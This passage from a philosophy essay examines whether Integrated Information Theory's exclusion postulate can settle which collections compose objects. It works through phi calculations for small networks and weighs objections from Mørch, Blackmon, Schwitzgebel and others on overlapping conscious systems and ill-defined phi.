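Tononi and his colleagues start from consciousness because they think its existence is the one thing nobody can doubt. They look for properties that every conceivable experience has, which they call axioms, and turn each into a requirement on the physical system that supports the experience. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, give five such requirements, which they call postulates:

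| Name | Every experience | So the physical system must |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | exists for whoever has it | have causes and effects within itself |
| Information | is specific | select one particular cause state and effect state |
| Integration | is a single whole | do this as a whole, not as separate parts |
| Exclusion | is definite | consist of a definite set of units |
| Composition | has a structure | contain subsets with causes and effects of their own |

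Exclusion is the axiom that concerns boundaries. You see your whole visual field, not just the left half, and you don't see the wall behind your head. Albantakis and colleagues infer that the system supporting this experience must have a definite border too. This doesn't establish where the border is, since an experience with a border could in principle belong to a large or small set of neurons. IIT therefore needs a quantity for comparing the sets and a reason for preferring the set with the most of it.

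The quantity measures cause-effect power, the ability to affect things and be affected by them. To find it, we imagine putting a system into each of its possible states and recording the probability of every next state. IIT uses only the resulting table of probabilities, whereas Markov blankets depend on how states vary together when nobody intervenes. Two rooms still warm from the same heating pipe have correlated temperatures, which is why they had no Markov blanket between them. But if heating either room directly doesn't change the other's temperature, neither room has any power over the other, and the correlation doesn't count in IIT.

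### Two units that swap

McQueen and Tsuchiya illustrate integration with a system of two units, A and B. Each is in state 0 or 1, and they swap states at every time step. If A is now 1 and B is 0, then A must have been 0 and B must have been 1 one step ago, and they will be in those states again one step from now.

The calculation is simplest in IIT 2.0, an early version of the theory. The pair has four possible states, and its current state leaves only one possibility for the next step. The information is therefore log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2 units. Taken alone, A has no information about its own next state, because that depends entirely on B, and the same goes for B. The integrated information is what the pair has beyond its parts:

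Φ(AB) = 2 − (0 + 0) = 2

Now put an identical pair, C and D, next to the first without connecting them. The four units have 16 possible states, and again the current state leaves only one possibility, so the information is log₂ 16 = 4. But AB accounts for 2 of those units and CD for the other 2:

Φ(ABCD) = 4 − (2 + 2) = 0

On this measure, there are two pairs that do not compose anything further, whereas a universalist would also count all four units together as an object.

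The score for AB depends on the version of the theory. McQueen and Tsuchiya get 1 instead of 2 in IIT 3.0, which compares probability distributions in a more complicated way. We therefore can't compare scores from different versions.

The connections also have to run both ways. If A affected B but B never affected A, the pair would have no integrated information. So a printer that receives signals from a computer and sends none back would not belong to any integrated system with it.

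### The least damaging cut

The current version, IIT 4.0, measures a system's integration by cutting the system and seeing how much difference this makes. Cutting a connection means replacing its signal with random noise. The resulting measure is called system integrated information, or φs. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) defines it in detail.

We first find the effect state that the system's current state specifies most strongly. For a given cut, the loss on the effect side is then

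φe = p log₂(p / p_cut)

where p is the probability of that effect state with the system intact and p_cut is its probability after the cut. A similar formula covers causes, and the smaller of the two losses counts. We then look for the cut that does the least damage. Albantakis and colleagues justify taking the minimum both times by a "principle of minimal existence", that nothing exists more than the least it exists. A chain that would snap at one weak link isn't a strong chain, however good its other links are.

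In the swap system p is 1, because the next state is certain. Putting noise on the connection from A to B makes B's next state a coin toss, so p_cut is 1/2 and the loss is 1. Putting noise on both connections makes p_cut 1/4 and the loss 2. To compare cuts of different sizes, IIT 4.0 divides each loss by the number of possible connections the cut removes. Both cuts then give 1. When cuts tie, Albantakis and colleagues take the one with the larger loss before division, so φs for AB is 2. For the two unconnected pairs, cutting between AB and CD causes no loss, so φs for ABCD is 0, as in the older version.

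Most systems are somewhere between these extremes. Marshall and colleagues calculated φs for three arrangements of four noisy units and compared it with each system's intrinsic information, which is roughly the uncut system's power over its own state. φs was 48% of the intrinsic information when every unit had the same pattern of connections, 21% when the units formed two tight pairs with weak connections between them, and 10% when three units were tightly connected and the fourth only loosely attached. The last two systems have a "fault line" where a cut makes relatively little difference.

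### Finding the maximum

Many overlapping sets of units can have a φs above zero. For example, a whole brain, its left half, and the brain minus one neuron might all qualify. IIT's rule for choosing between them is the principle of maximal existence, which states that "what exists is what exists the most". Albantakis and colleagues reason that if a set counts as one entity because it has the highest φs, that is also a reason not to count any overlapping set with a lower φs.

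Marshall and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

1. List every candidate, meaning every set of one or more units. With n units there are 2ⁿ − 1 of them.
2. Calculate φs for each, holding everything outside the candidate fixed in its current state.
3. Take the candidate with the highest φs. This is a complex, a system that counts.
4. Remove every other candidate that shares a unit with it, whether smaller, larger or only partly overlapping.
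5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the remaining candidates until there are none left.

If overlapping candidates tie for the highest φs, they exclude each other, and the search continues without them.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Four units, A, B, C and D, form 15 candidates. At first the connections between the pairs AB and CD are fairly strong, and later they become stronger:

| Candidate | φs at first | Result | φs later | Result |
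|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1.2 | complex | 1.2 | out, overlaps ABCD |
| ABCD | 1.0 | out, overlaps AB | 1.3 | complex |
| CD | 0.7 | complex | 0.7 | out, overlaps ABCD |
| Each of the other 12 | below 0.5 | out | below 0.5 | out |

At first AB has the highest score, so it is a complex, and ABCD drops out because it contains AB. Of the remaining sets (C, D and CD), CD has the highest score, so it is a complex too, which makes two systems.

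CD succeeds with a score of 0.7, although the overlapping ABCD has 1.0, because the search is done in stages. McQueen and Tsuchiya use a stricter wording, in which a composite must have more integrated information than any overlapping candidate, so CD would fail and only AB would count. Albantakis and colleagues treat this condition as sufficient for being a complex, but their search doesn't make it necessary.

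Now suppose the connections between the pairs grow stronger until ABCD scores 1.3. In a real system this would probably change the other scores too, but we can hold them fixed to keep the example simple. ABCD is now the only complex, although AB still scores 1.2 and CD still scores 0.7. Strengthening the connections between the pairs has reduced the number of systems from two to one without making either pair less integrated.

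Marshall and colleagues ran the full search on a simulated network of eight units, which form 255 candidate systems. Five of the units, A to E, had their strongest connections in a ring. A sixth, F, was strongly connected only to itself, and the last two, G and H, were noisy units strongly connected to each other. The search found three complexes: F alone (φs = 0.49), the ring of five (0.12), and the pair GH (0.06). F's much higher score did not rule out the ring, because the two share no units.

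This kind of comparison can find a boundary because adding units can raise φs and then lower it. φs stayed low as B, C and D were added to A one at a time, because the last unit's inputs could always be cut off without touching a strong connection. Adding E closed the ring, and φs rose sharply. Adding F, G or H to the ring then lowered it.

### Choosing the units

The search so far starts with units that have already been chosen. But a brain can be described as a set of regions, neurons or molecules, and its time steps can last a second or a microsecond. Its states can also be defined in different ways. For example, we could record only whether a neuron fires within a tenth of a second, or count how many times it fires. These choices make up the grain of the description.

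IIT also uses the principle of maximal existence to choose the grain, selecting the one that gives the complex its highest φs. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, explain that grouping small units into larger ones can raise φs when the larger units influence one another more reliably or are harder to separate. Each larger unit must itself be more integrated than any of its parts. Otherwise we could build a complex out of units that aren't themselves integrated, which Albantakis and colleagues describe as making something out of nothing. The larger unit doesn't need to have a higher φs than the complex that contains it, because it counts only as a constituent of that complex.

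IIT has an advantage over Markov blankets because it is supposed to determine whether a system's units are neurons or molecules, instead of leaving that choice to the neuroscientist. In practice, people still start from a convenient grain, as Marshall and colleagues do in their examples.

IIT also requires that the units' next states be independent of one another, given the present state of the whole system. This helps with the house example, where an engineer made a blanket disappear by recording the difference between the street's temperature and the room's. Any random disturbance that warms the room also changes that difference, so the room's temperature and the difference can't both be units. However, the requirement excludes nothing in a system without randomness, because there are no disturbances for the units to share.

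### Two kinds of phi

IIT 4.0 uses φs to identify which set of units is a complex. It then uses capital Φ, or structure integrated information, to measure how much consciousness that complex has. Earlier versions, including the ones McQueen and Tsuchiya use, also used Φ to select the complex from the candidate sets.

To calculate Φ in the current version of the theory, we go through the subsets of the complex and find the causes and effects that each one specifies within it. Tononi and Boly call these links "distinctions", and the overlaps between them "relations". Each distinction and relation has an integration value, and Φ is the sum of these values.

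This sum can grow very fast with the number of units. A complex of two binary units has at most 3 distinctions and 7 relations, while a complex of four has at most 15 and 32,767. In the first stage of our example, ABCD could therefore have had a larger Φ than AB, but this would not have changed the result, because ABCD had already lost on φs. If candidates competed on Φ instead, large sets would have a large advantage, and the boundaries might be in quite different places.

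### A boundary without a threshold

The best argument for this rule is that it avoids both problems that made exact blankets hard to use. Nobody has to choose how much leakage to allow. Suppose we add a very weak two-way connection between two separate swapping pairs. A strict blanket rule would count even this connection as a leak. In IIT, the connection gives the set of four a tiny φs, far below the score of either pair, so both pairs keep their boundaries. They would also keep them with a somewhat stronger connection, up to a limit set by the pairs' own scores.

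The rule also rejects most collections. A universalist who starts with four units has 15 things to count, including the units themselves. In our example, IIT leaves two complexes in the first stage and one in the second. No unit belongs to two complexes, so we can count them without the risk of counting the same thing twice at different scales, a risk that remains with nested blankets.

It also gives restricted composition a reply to the vagueness argument. Lewis and Sider asked how a tiny difference between neighbouring cases could make something exist. If the connections between AB and CD strengthen gradually, so that the φs of ABCD rises from 1.0 to 1.3, the number of systems changes suddenly as the score passes 1.2. This cut-off is sharp but not arbitrary, because 1.2 is the φs of AB. Above it, the four units together are harder to separate than A and B are.

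McQueen and Tsuchiya conclude that integrated information is the "front-runner" among proposed restrictions on composition. I think they are right that it avoids vagueness in systems where every φs is defined and no overlapping candidates tie. Unlike "close enough" and "firmly attached", the rule excludes some things without anyone having to choose a cutoff.

### Do blankets and complexes coincide?

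IIT doesn't allow one complex to contain another, so it can't pick out exactly the same systems as the Markov blanket framework, which allows blankets within blankets. For example, at most one of a liver cell, the liver it belongs to and the whole person can be a complex.

The two approaches also seem to differ on where a person's mind ends. Hohwy puts the boundary at the sense organs and the spinal cord, while Kirchhoff and Kiverstein put it around the body or even further out. Tononi and Boly expect a person's main complex to lie within the cerebral cortex, mostly towards the back and centre. They regard the body as a well-defined but "extrinsic" entity, which exists for others and not for itself. So the eyes, which are part of the blanket on Hohwy's view, would be outside the complex.

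A bacterium could satisfy Friston's definition exactly and still have a φs of zero. Suppose that the receptors in its membrane are its sensory states, and that the filaments beneath the membrane affect them only through the surrounding fluid, for instance by moving the cell. Friston's table of permitted influences allows this. To calculate φs for the cell, however, we have to hold the fluid fixed. The receptors then affect the inside of the cell, but nothing in the rest of the cell affects the receptors. Cutting the connections back to the receptors changes nothing, because there are none, so φs for the whole cell is zero. Any complex that included both the receptors and the chemistry inside would also have to include some of the fluid.

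*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (Kearney, May 2026) connects the two frameworks mathematically. It starts from the principle of maximum caliber, a method from physics for assigning probabilities to the paths a system might take. Among all the assignments that fit what we know, the method selects the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least. The paper shows that the probability distributions central to IIT 3.0 can be derived from this principle. It then defines information as the distance between what a system actually does and the maximum-caliber prediction.

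In the swap system, if we know only that the units swap, the least committed expectation gives each of the four starting states a probability of 1/4. Learning the actual state leaves one path out of four, so the distance is log₂ 4 = 2, the same amount of information as in the IIT 2.0 calculation.

Researchers already knew that minimising free energy is closely related to maximising entropy under constraints. Kearney models systems that predict their sensory input and finds that information, on the new definition, is one of the terms in their free energy. In a model of a system's average behaviour over a long period, this term is the Bayesian surprise, which measures how far new data move a system away from its prior expectations. In a model of a network of neurons, the term is the penalty for inaccurate predictions. This might help explain why integrated information and Bayesian surprise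 had a rank correlation of 0.88 in an experiment on cultured neurons that Kearney cites.

The result connects the quantities in the two theories, not their boundaries. To calculate free energy, Kearney has to assume a blanket that separates the system from its surroundings, and acknowledges that blankets "may be arbitrarily drawn" in an interconnected system. In Kearney's account of IIT, the exclusion rule is a separate step that doesn't follow from maximum caliber. Even a perfect correlation between integrated information and surprise wouldn't determine the boundary, because we have to decide which neurons to include before we can calculate either.

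Kearney also acknowledges that the exact relation between the new measure and Φ is unproven, as is the existence of a system that meets all the conditions for the formal link to the free energy principle. The derivation concerns the distributions in IIT 3.0, while the current version of the theory uses φs to define boundaries.

One could still try to combine the rules by listing every system that has a blanket and choosing the one with the highest φs. This would select one of several nested blankets, but only by using φs to compare them, and the list might omit the system with the highest φs overall. In the bacterium, the chemistry and filaments without the receptors could have a higher φs than the whole cell, whether or not they have an exact blanket of their own.

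## Should parts form a whole only where integration is at its maximum?

Tononi and his colleagues look for the highest score in order to find conscious systems. McQueen and Tsuchiya use the same search to answer the composition question for objects of every kind. Under their rule, some non-overlapping things compose an object if and only if they meet at least one of these conditions:

1. They are a complex, which in this version means a local maximum of Φ.
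2. They have nonzero φ relative to a complex.

In IIT 3.0, which McQueen and Tsuchiya use, φ belongs to the parts of a complex and measures how irreducible a part's causes and effects within the complex are. This φ is different from the φs of IIT 4.0.

### Making room for parts

Complexes never overlap, so if only complexes were composite objects, no composite could contain another. A brain region that was a complex would contain no neurons, molecules or atoms, only the partless things that the calculation started from. The condition about φ allows a complex to have such composite parts. In the pair of units that swap states, for example, A and B each have nonzero φ relative to AB, so the pair and both units exist. If Φ is also a criterion for consciousness, the φ of a part helps determine what the complex's experiences are like.

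The condition allows many objects within a complex. Four units form 15 sets, and if all four belong to one complex, every set with nonzero φ counts as an object. In a richly connected complex that could be all 15, as many as a universalist would count. So the rule is stricter about sets that extend beyond a complex than about sets inside it. For example, a foursome doesn't exist if a pair within it has more Φ, but a pair can still exist as part of a foursome that has more Φ.

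It is less clear that the condition allows a brain to contain atoms. Mørch says in *Is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness Compatible with Russellian Panpsychism?* that a brain has more Φ as a system of neurons than as a system of particles. If neurons are the units, then only neurons and groups of neurons have φ. An atom inside a neuron is neither, and it can't be a complex, because it overlaps a complex with far more Φ. McQueen and Tsuchiya would have to extend their condition to the parts of units, or the brain would again contain no atoms.

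### What the rule adds to life and consciousness

This restriction builds on two older ones. Van Inwagen held that only living things are composite, because only they maintain themselves. Merricks held that only conscious beings are composite, because only they have causal powers beyond those of their parts. McQueen and Tsuchiya replace both features with more precise ones.

They replace self-maintenance with feedback, in which what A does to B influences what B then does to A. Without feedback, outside inputs determine everything that happens in a system, and the system makes no difference to itself. One advantage of this criterion is that it allows water molecules to exist, since their atoms may well influence one another in both directions. Van Inwagen has to deny that water molecules exist because they aren't alive. However, feedback is not the same as self-maintenance. Two units that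 swap states have feedback, but they don't repair themselves or keep anything going.

They replace irreducible causal powers with Φ. To defend the claim that only conscious beings have such powers, Merricks argued for a strong form of mind–body dualism, but many philosophers found his argument unpersuasive. Φ doesn't require dualism, and researchers have found that rough proxies for it rise and fall with consciousness. That evidence supports a link between integration and consciousness, but it doesn't bear on whether lakes exist, because nobody has an independent test for a lake's existence to check a measurement of Φ against.

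### Lakes, classrooms and starlings

Nobody can calculate Φ exactly for anything as large as a person or a tree. McQueen and Tsuchiya therefore ask at what scale feedback is most common, and treat the answer as a guide to where Φ peaks. In this table, only the first verdict comes from a calculation:

| Case | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Two units that swap states | the pair exists | exact calculation |
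| Water molecule | probably exists | a guess that its atoms give each other feedback |
| Lake | undecided | no estimate for the lake against a single molecule |
| Classroom | students, but no class | estimate: much more feedback within brains than between them |
| Forest | undecided | evidence of feedback within trees and between them |
| Flock of starlings | birds, but no flock | estimate from numbers of connections |
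| Internet with its users | people, but nothing larger so far | estimate: brains are the most integrated systems known |
| Table | probably no table | estimate: little feedback at any scale |

The lake shows how unusual the rule is. The fish have far more Φ than the lake, but they aren't parts of it, so their Φ doesn't affect whether it exists. The lake exists if it has more Φ than any collection of water within it. If no collection has more Φ than a single molecule, there are only molecules. McQueen and Tsuchiya add that the result can change as the state of the whole network fluctuates. A lake might therefore go in and out of existence without gaining or losing any water.

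Whether a forest counts as a whole is unclear for a different reason. Most of the feedback in a forest seems to occur inside individual trees, but underground fungal networks let trees share water and nutrients and pass on signals about insects and drought. Integration might be at its maximum in the forest, the individual trees or the trees' cells.

The argument about starlings relies on counting connections. Each bird in a flock matches the speed and direction of its nearest seven or so neighbours, whereas a neuron in a typical mammalian brain has feedback with 1,000 to 10,000 others. It is plausible that a bird's brain has a higher Φ than the flock, but these counts are weak evidence for it, because Φ depends on how much damage the least damaging cut does. Tononi and Koch (2014) point out in *Consciousness* that the human cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons,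 yet it apparently has little to do with consciousness. Tononi attributes this to its modules having few connections with one another. To compare a flock with a brain, we would need to know how much damage the least damaging cut does to each.

McQueen and Tsuchiya also make a mistake in the classroom case when they write that the students' brains, "and therefore, the students", exclude the class. If a student's complex is a region of her cortex, as Tononi and Boly expect, then the whole student overlaps it and has less Φ. She isn't a complex, and she isn't part of one either, because she is larger than the complex. Taken literally, the rule implies that neither the class nor the students exist, only highly integrated regions of their brains. The same applies to the starlings. This is a worse result than denying that tables exist, since van Inwagen and Merricks both accept that people do.

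### Can we do without tables?

McQueen and Tsuchiya accept that their rule probably leaves out tables and chairs. In its defense, they doubt that everyday familiarity with furniture tells us much about metaphysics. They also appeal to the old Eleatic principle that to exist is to have causal powers, to which IIT adds that a composite must have causal powers over itself. Finally, they follow van Inwagen in treating "There is a table in the room" as literally false, but a good enough way to convey that some things in the room are arranged in the shape of a table.

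The appeal to causal powers doesn't by itself rule out tables, because a table can hold up a cup and so passes the Eleatic test. Only IIT's added requirement that integration be at its maximum rules tables out, and someone who believes in tables has no reason to accept that requirement. One could reply that the molecules do all the holding up, but that is Merricks's argument, and it doesn't depend on Φ.

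The paraphrase works, but a nihilist can use it just as well for tables, lakes, birds and people. McQueen and Tsuchiya say that a major reason to restrict composition is to respect ordinary judgments that nihilists and universalists have to reject, so they weaken their own case against nihilism each time they explain away such a judgment.

### Does one experience require one system?

The rule for objects comes from IIT's exclusion postulate, which the theory's proponents derive from the definiteness of experience. Tononi and Koch hold that nobody has a second, simultaneous experience with less content, or one that flows by the microsecond or by the hour. They infer from this that overlapping systems can't both be conscious.

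The philosopher Tim Bayne objects that the axiom that consciousness is always definite is controversial, since several philosophers reject it. Mørch quotes this objection in a symposium on his paper *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory*. She replies that an axiom only has to be evident on introspection, and that most of these philosophers disagree for reasons other than introspection. Introspection isn't decisive, because people can misjudge their own experience, so she suggests that successful tests of the corresponding postulate could also support an axiom.

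Exclusion would be hard to test directly. Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, asks how we could ever find out that we were part of another conscious entity. Some indirect support comes from deep sleep and anaesthesia, where Φ doesn't fall to zero. Mørch notes that exclusion would explain why consciousness disappears anyway, if the Φ of the whole region drops below that of some of its parts. Nobody has measured whether it does.

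The number of conscious subjects may be indefinite even if experiences are definite. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue in *Counting Subjects* that it can be indeterminate whether there are zero conscious subjects or one, or whether there is one or several.

A bigger problem is that even if every experience is definite, definite borders don't guarantee a single system. Switzerland has a definite border, and so does each of its cantons. Mørch (2025), in *Why Consciousness Can't Overlap*, makes this point about conscious systems and credits it to the philosopher David Chalmers. The axiom rules out a blurred border around a system, but not a second sharp border around one of its parts. Cerullo similarly objects that the postulate stretches the fact that we have one experience at a time beyond what it means.

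Introspection can't show that a brain contains only one conscious system. Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, points out that if several overlapping systems were conscious, each would find only its own experience and conclude that it was alone. He thinks medicine provides some evidence that our brains do contain overlapping conscious systems. Before certain brain operations, doctors anaesthetise one hemisphere at a time to locate language and memory. One patient whose left hemisphere was anaesthetised looked at objects and felt that every word was on the tip of his tongue. Blackmon argues that the waking hemisphere could notice the loss only if it had been conscious beforehand, when it was part of a larger conscious brain.

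A defender of IIT can say that the complex shrank to one hemisphere when the drug took effect. Blackmon replies that the hemisphere would then either have false memories or remember what it was like to be something else. The second option isn't so strange, because the hemisphere could have kept memory traces from when it belonged to the larger complex, and traces may be all that remembering requires. The patient's report fits both views.

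Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, finds a similar gap in IIT's rule for mechanisms, which are units or groups of units within a system, and tries to fill it. Suppose a mechanism contributed to someone's visual experience in two ways, one making a patch red and the other making it blue. The patch would then be both colours, which the axiom forbids. If the mechanism contributed to two experiences instead, Moon thinks they would merge, as when people with synaesthesia see sounds. This argument doesn't carry over easily to whole systems. If two overlapping systems each had an experience, neither would need to contain a patch of two colours, so we would have to show separately that sharing neurons means sharing an experience.

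Mørch has a better argument against overlap, based on what a subject is. She prefers a view that goes back to Hume, on which a subject is just a bundle of experiences unified with one another. For the bundle to be complete, those experiences must not be unified with anything else. Suppose that experiences A, B and C belong to one subject, and A, B, C and D to another. The first subject can exist only if D isn't unified with A, B and C, and the second only if it is, so they can't both exist.

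If Mørch's view of subjects is right, it rules out overlap without appeal to Φ. But it doesn't support choosing the system with the maximum Φ. On that view, when A, B, C and D are all unified, the subject is the largest bundle, whereas under IIT's rule a small system often excludes a larger one that contains it, because the small one has higher Φ.

### Counting causes twice

Tononi also appeals to simplicity. If a system already accounts for some causes and effects, overlapping systems would make no further difference, so we shouldn't add them. For example, if all four units in ABCD jointly determine what happens next, treating AB, ABC and BCD as further causes would count the same causation several times.

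Exclusion prevents this, but so do milder rules. Moon observes that keeping causes to the minimum needn't mean keeping only one. Mørch adds that a part isn't a separate entity from the whole, so it isn't extravagant to accept the parts once you accept the whole. Blackmon compares consciousness with mass and temperature, which physicists ascribe to both a thing and its parts without having to choose between them. If a loaded lorry weighs ten tonnes and its cargo four, it would be a mistake to add them and get fourteen, but that is no reason to say the cargo weighs nothing.

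McQueen and Tsuchiya can't easily use the argument from simplicity anyway. Their condition about φ accepts parts precisely because those parts have causes and effects of their own within the complex. If overlapping causes are acceptable there, a ban on double counting can't be the reason to deny that the students in a classroom form a whole.

### The duplicate in other surroundings

Whether a system is a maximum of Φ isn't a fact about that system alone, just as someone can stop being the tallest person in a room when a taller person walks in. Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, argues that this is awkward for IIT, because whether you are conscious seems to be intrinsic, so that changes in your surroundings couldn't alter it without first affecting your brain.

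Blackmon turns this into an argument about duplicates:

1. Take a complex, T, and a part of it, S. Under the exclusion postulate, S isn't conscious.
2. Build an exact physical copy of S, and feed it recorded signals identical to those that S receives from the rest of T.
3. Make sure that the copy doesn't overlap anything with more Φ. The copy is then a complex, so it is conscious.
4. S and its copy are physically identical and go through the same states, yet only the copy is conscious.

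In the earlier four-unit example, AB scores 1.2 and isn't a complex because it is part of ABCD, which scores 1.3, but a copy of AB running on recorded signals would be a complex. Blackmon concludes that IIT commits us to real zombies, which philosophers define as unconscious physical duplicates of conscious beings. IIT would also let you infer from knowing that you are conscious, without examining anything else, that nothing containing you has more Φ than you do.

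Mørch takes IIT's axiom of intrinsicality to mean that experience exists for itself, which still allows it to depend on its surroundings in other ways. This reading makes IIT consistent, even though the axiom might seem to rule out any such dependence. It does not resolve the problem raised by Blackmon's duplicates.

Her main defence is that other theories have the same problem. She identifies three claims that almost no theory of consciousness can combine: consciousness is intrinsic, conscious systems don't overlap, and more fundamental properties constitute consciousness. On global workspace theory, for example, consciousness depends on a structure that shares information across the brain. A global workspace minus one neuron is usually still a global workspace. Either both are conscious, and they overlap, or only the largest is, and then consciousness depends on a comparison with other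 systems and isn't intrinsic. Merricks used a version of this puzzle to argue that the physical parts of a person don't settle whether she is conscious.

Giving up the exclusion postulate wouldn't make consciousness fully intrinsic in IIT either. A system's Φ depends on background conditions, the states of outside units that we hold fixed during the calculation. Changing those conditions can change Φ even when every unit in the system stays in the same state. Mørch prefers the view that reaching maximal Φ causes simpler forms of consciousness to fuse into a new one, which is not identical to Φ. The new consciousness could then be intrinsic even though its cause isn't. This solution requires an additional law of nature, and Blackmon points out that the duplicates would still differ.

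The objection also affects McQueen and Tsuchiya's rule for objects, though less often. Under that rule, a part inside a larger complex still exists because it has φ, but a system that only partly overlaps a stronger one doesn't exist. Suppose that AB scores 1.0 and BC scores 1.2, and that BC is a complex. AB includes A, which isn't in BC, so AB has no φ relative to BC and doesn't exist. If we replace C with a recording that sends B the same signals, BC loses its feedback and AB becomes an object, even though nothing has happened to A or B.

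### When a group overtakes its members

Blackmon's duplicates live in different surroundings, but the same dependence on surroundings can also switch off consciousness in people who stay where they are. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *Why Tononi Should Allow That Conscious Entities Can Have Conscious Parts*, objects that IIT's ban on nesting abandons the appealing principle that beings broadly alike in behaviour, self-reports, sophistication and evolutionary history shouldn't differ radically in whether they are conscious.

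Suppose a group of people exchange messages that integrate them more and more closely, until the group's Φ is just below that of each member's brain. Adding one more channel then raises the group's Φ above that of each brain. The members keep talking and describing what they see and feel, and their brains have hardly changed, but under the exclusion postulate none of them is conscious any more. Blackmon attributes a similar case to the science writer John Horgan. Cerullo reports another from Schwitzgebel, in which a person loses consciousness because a tiny organism has become part of her brain, and the brain and organism together have more Φ than the brain alone.

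In her version, Mørch imagines brains connected in a grid, each to a few neighbours. A grid of ten brains has much less Φ than any one of them. But in some grids Φ rises in proportion to the number of elements, so after perhaps a trillion additions the grid could have more Φ than any single brain. When one more brain at the edge takes the grid past that point, all the others immediately lose consciousness, although the added brain has had no effect on most of them.

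Tononi replies to Mørch that real connections are noisy, and that with any noise, adding elements eventually stops raising Φ. In practice, this may well prevent a grid from surpassing human brains in Φ. Mørch answers that a noiseless grid still seems possible in principle, and that even in a physically realistic world, a grid of simpler conscious things, each with less Φ than a brain, could surpass those things in Φ.

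She also defends IIT in part. The sudden loss looks like action at a distance, but no signal travels from the new brain to the others. They lose a status that depends on comparison, just as the tallest person in a hall stops being the tallest when someone taller enters. This answers the worry about physics, but it is less reassuring about consciousness, which most people don't regard as a matter of rank.

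IIT's proponents can also reject Schwitzgebel's principle. They already hold that a computer could behave exactly as we do and experience almost nothing, because its parts have the wrong causal organisation. But this reply works best when the systems being compared differ internally. In the group, each member has practically the same brain before and after the change, and in Blackmon's argument the duplicates are physically identical.

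McQueen and Tsuchiya's rule has much milder consequences here. They consider whether the internet could one day have more Φ than its users' brains, and doubt that people would want a network so interconnected that it was difficult to control. If this did happen, they expect our brains would still exist as parts with nonzero φ, so the change would add an object without removing the brains. People would lose their experiences only if Φ were also assumed to be a criterion for consciousness.

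### Limiting exclusion to one grain

Dropping exclusion altogether would mean that a conscious group no longer ends its members' consciousness, but Mørch thinks the drawbacks are too great. Nations and galaxies would be conscious, because they have some Φ. So would your brain minus one neuron, your brain minus a different neuron, and so on. IIT would also lose its neat explanation of why consciousness disappears under anaesthesia.

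In her paper on Russellian panpsychism, the view that consciousness is the inner nature of everything physical, Mørch proposes a compromise. Conscious systems at the same grain would never overlap, and a coarser grain would support consciousness only if it had more Φ than every finer one. A brain described in neurons could then be conscious along with its particles. The brain minus one neuron could not also be conscious, because it overlaps with the whole brain at the same grain. The internet and the galaxy would remain unconscious as long as they had less Φ than a brain.

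Mørch designed this to reconcile IIT with panpsychism, but it would also let some members of conscious groups remain conscious. If the units of the group are whole people, the group has a coarser grain than a brain made of neurons, and both could be conscious. But if the group's Φ peaked when we described it neuron by neuron, the group and its members' brains would have the same grain, so they couldn't both be conscious. Within a grain, a system's consciousness would also still depend on how its Φ compares with that of overlapping systems, so Blackmon's argument would still apply.

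The compromise has its own problem with experiences that seem uniform. Suppose you see the smallest patch of green that you can experience, and it looks completely uniform. If the particles in your brain have experiences that make up yours, the patch might consist of tinier experiences of blue and yellow. It would then be both uniform and not uniform, unless an experience can differ from how it appears, which many panpsychists deny.

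### Subjects, objects and what truly exists

The reasons for exclusion are strongest when we are counting conscious subjects. We seem to have one experience at a time, and Mørch's argument about bundles gives some reason to think that subjects can't share experiences. Neither reason applies to ordinary objects. Nobody thinks that a car and its engine can't both exist. McQueen and Tsuchiya recognise this when they allow parts inside a complex, but they still apply exclusion to anything larger than a complex, where their only justification is the argument from simplicity. Exclusion could therefore hold for every conscious subject but not for students, lakes and tables.

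IIT's proponents go further than McQueen and Tsuchiya, holding that only what exists for itself truly exists. On this view, only complexes truly exist, and whole bodies do not. A table exists only in the weaker sense that it makes a difference to conscious beings who see it or put things on it. This avoids the odd claim that there are no tables, but Φ no longer determines where a table ends, so we would need another rule for that.

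Mørch (2023) observes in *Is IIT empirically testable, and what does it say about the metaphysics of consciousness?* that such claims point towards idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental. Ignacio Cea, Niccolo Negro and Camilo Miguel Signorelli (2023) object in *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0's Realist Idealism* that this is in tension with IIT's realism about a world outside our own experience. The problem appears in the calculation of Φ, which begins with units that we can put into different states and observe. If only complexes truly exist, the units inside a complex do not truly exist, even though its Φ depends entirely on them.

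On this ontology, nothing that truly exists has parts that truly exist, because no complex is part of another. McQueen and Tsuchiya took the exclusion postulate from IIT to defend a middle position on composition, between nihilism and universalism, but combined with IIT's own account of existence, the postulate implies nihilism.

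## Is the maximum well defined and unique?

McQueen and Tsuchiya say that their rule "completely avoids vagueness for a particular class of systems". These are networks of separate units, each with a finite number of states, in which the network's present state fixes the probabilities of its next state. They admit that IIT 3.0 applies only to these networks, and it isn't obvious that a lake or a brain is one.

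"Tallest in the room" needs no cutoff, but it picks out one person only if everyone has a height and nobody ties for first. Similarly, maximal integrated information might not pick out one system, because a candidate might have no value, several values, or the same value as another candidate that overlaps it.

### Systems with memory

Barrett and Mediano (2019) first argued that some systems have no score, in *The Phi Measure of Integrated Information is not Well-Defined for General Physical Systems*. Seven years later, Barrett, Milinkovic, Mediano and colleagues (April 2026) repeated the criticism in *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood*. They add that nobody has calculated φs or Φ for a real physical system.

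The problem arises when the next state depends on earlier states as well as the present one. For example, suppose a lamp is off for two seconds, then on for one, over and over, and we record once a second only whether it is on. If it is off now, it will come on next if it was also off a second ago, and stay off if it wasn't. IIT's formulas need the probability of the next state given the present state alone. To get one, we would have to decide how likely each of the two pasts is, and the formulas don't specify these probabilities.

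We could remove the memory by recording which of the lamp's three phases it is in. So whether a system has memory depends on the grain we use to describe it. But IIT has to compare all grains to find the one with the highest φs, and it can't finish the comparison if even one grain has no φs value. Barrett and colleagues conclude that IIT gives no result for brains, because brains have memory at the grains scientists typically use to model them.

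Barrett and Mediano considered treating every possible past as equally likely. This doesn't always work, because the result may not converge as we include more of the past. For example, it doesn't converge for a random walk, which drifts up and down without tending to return to any particular value.

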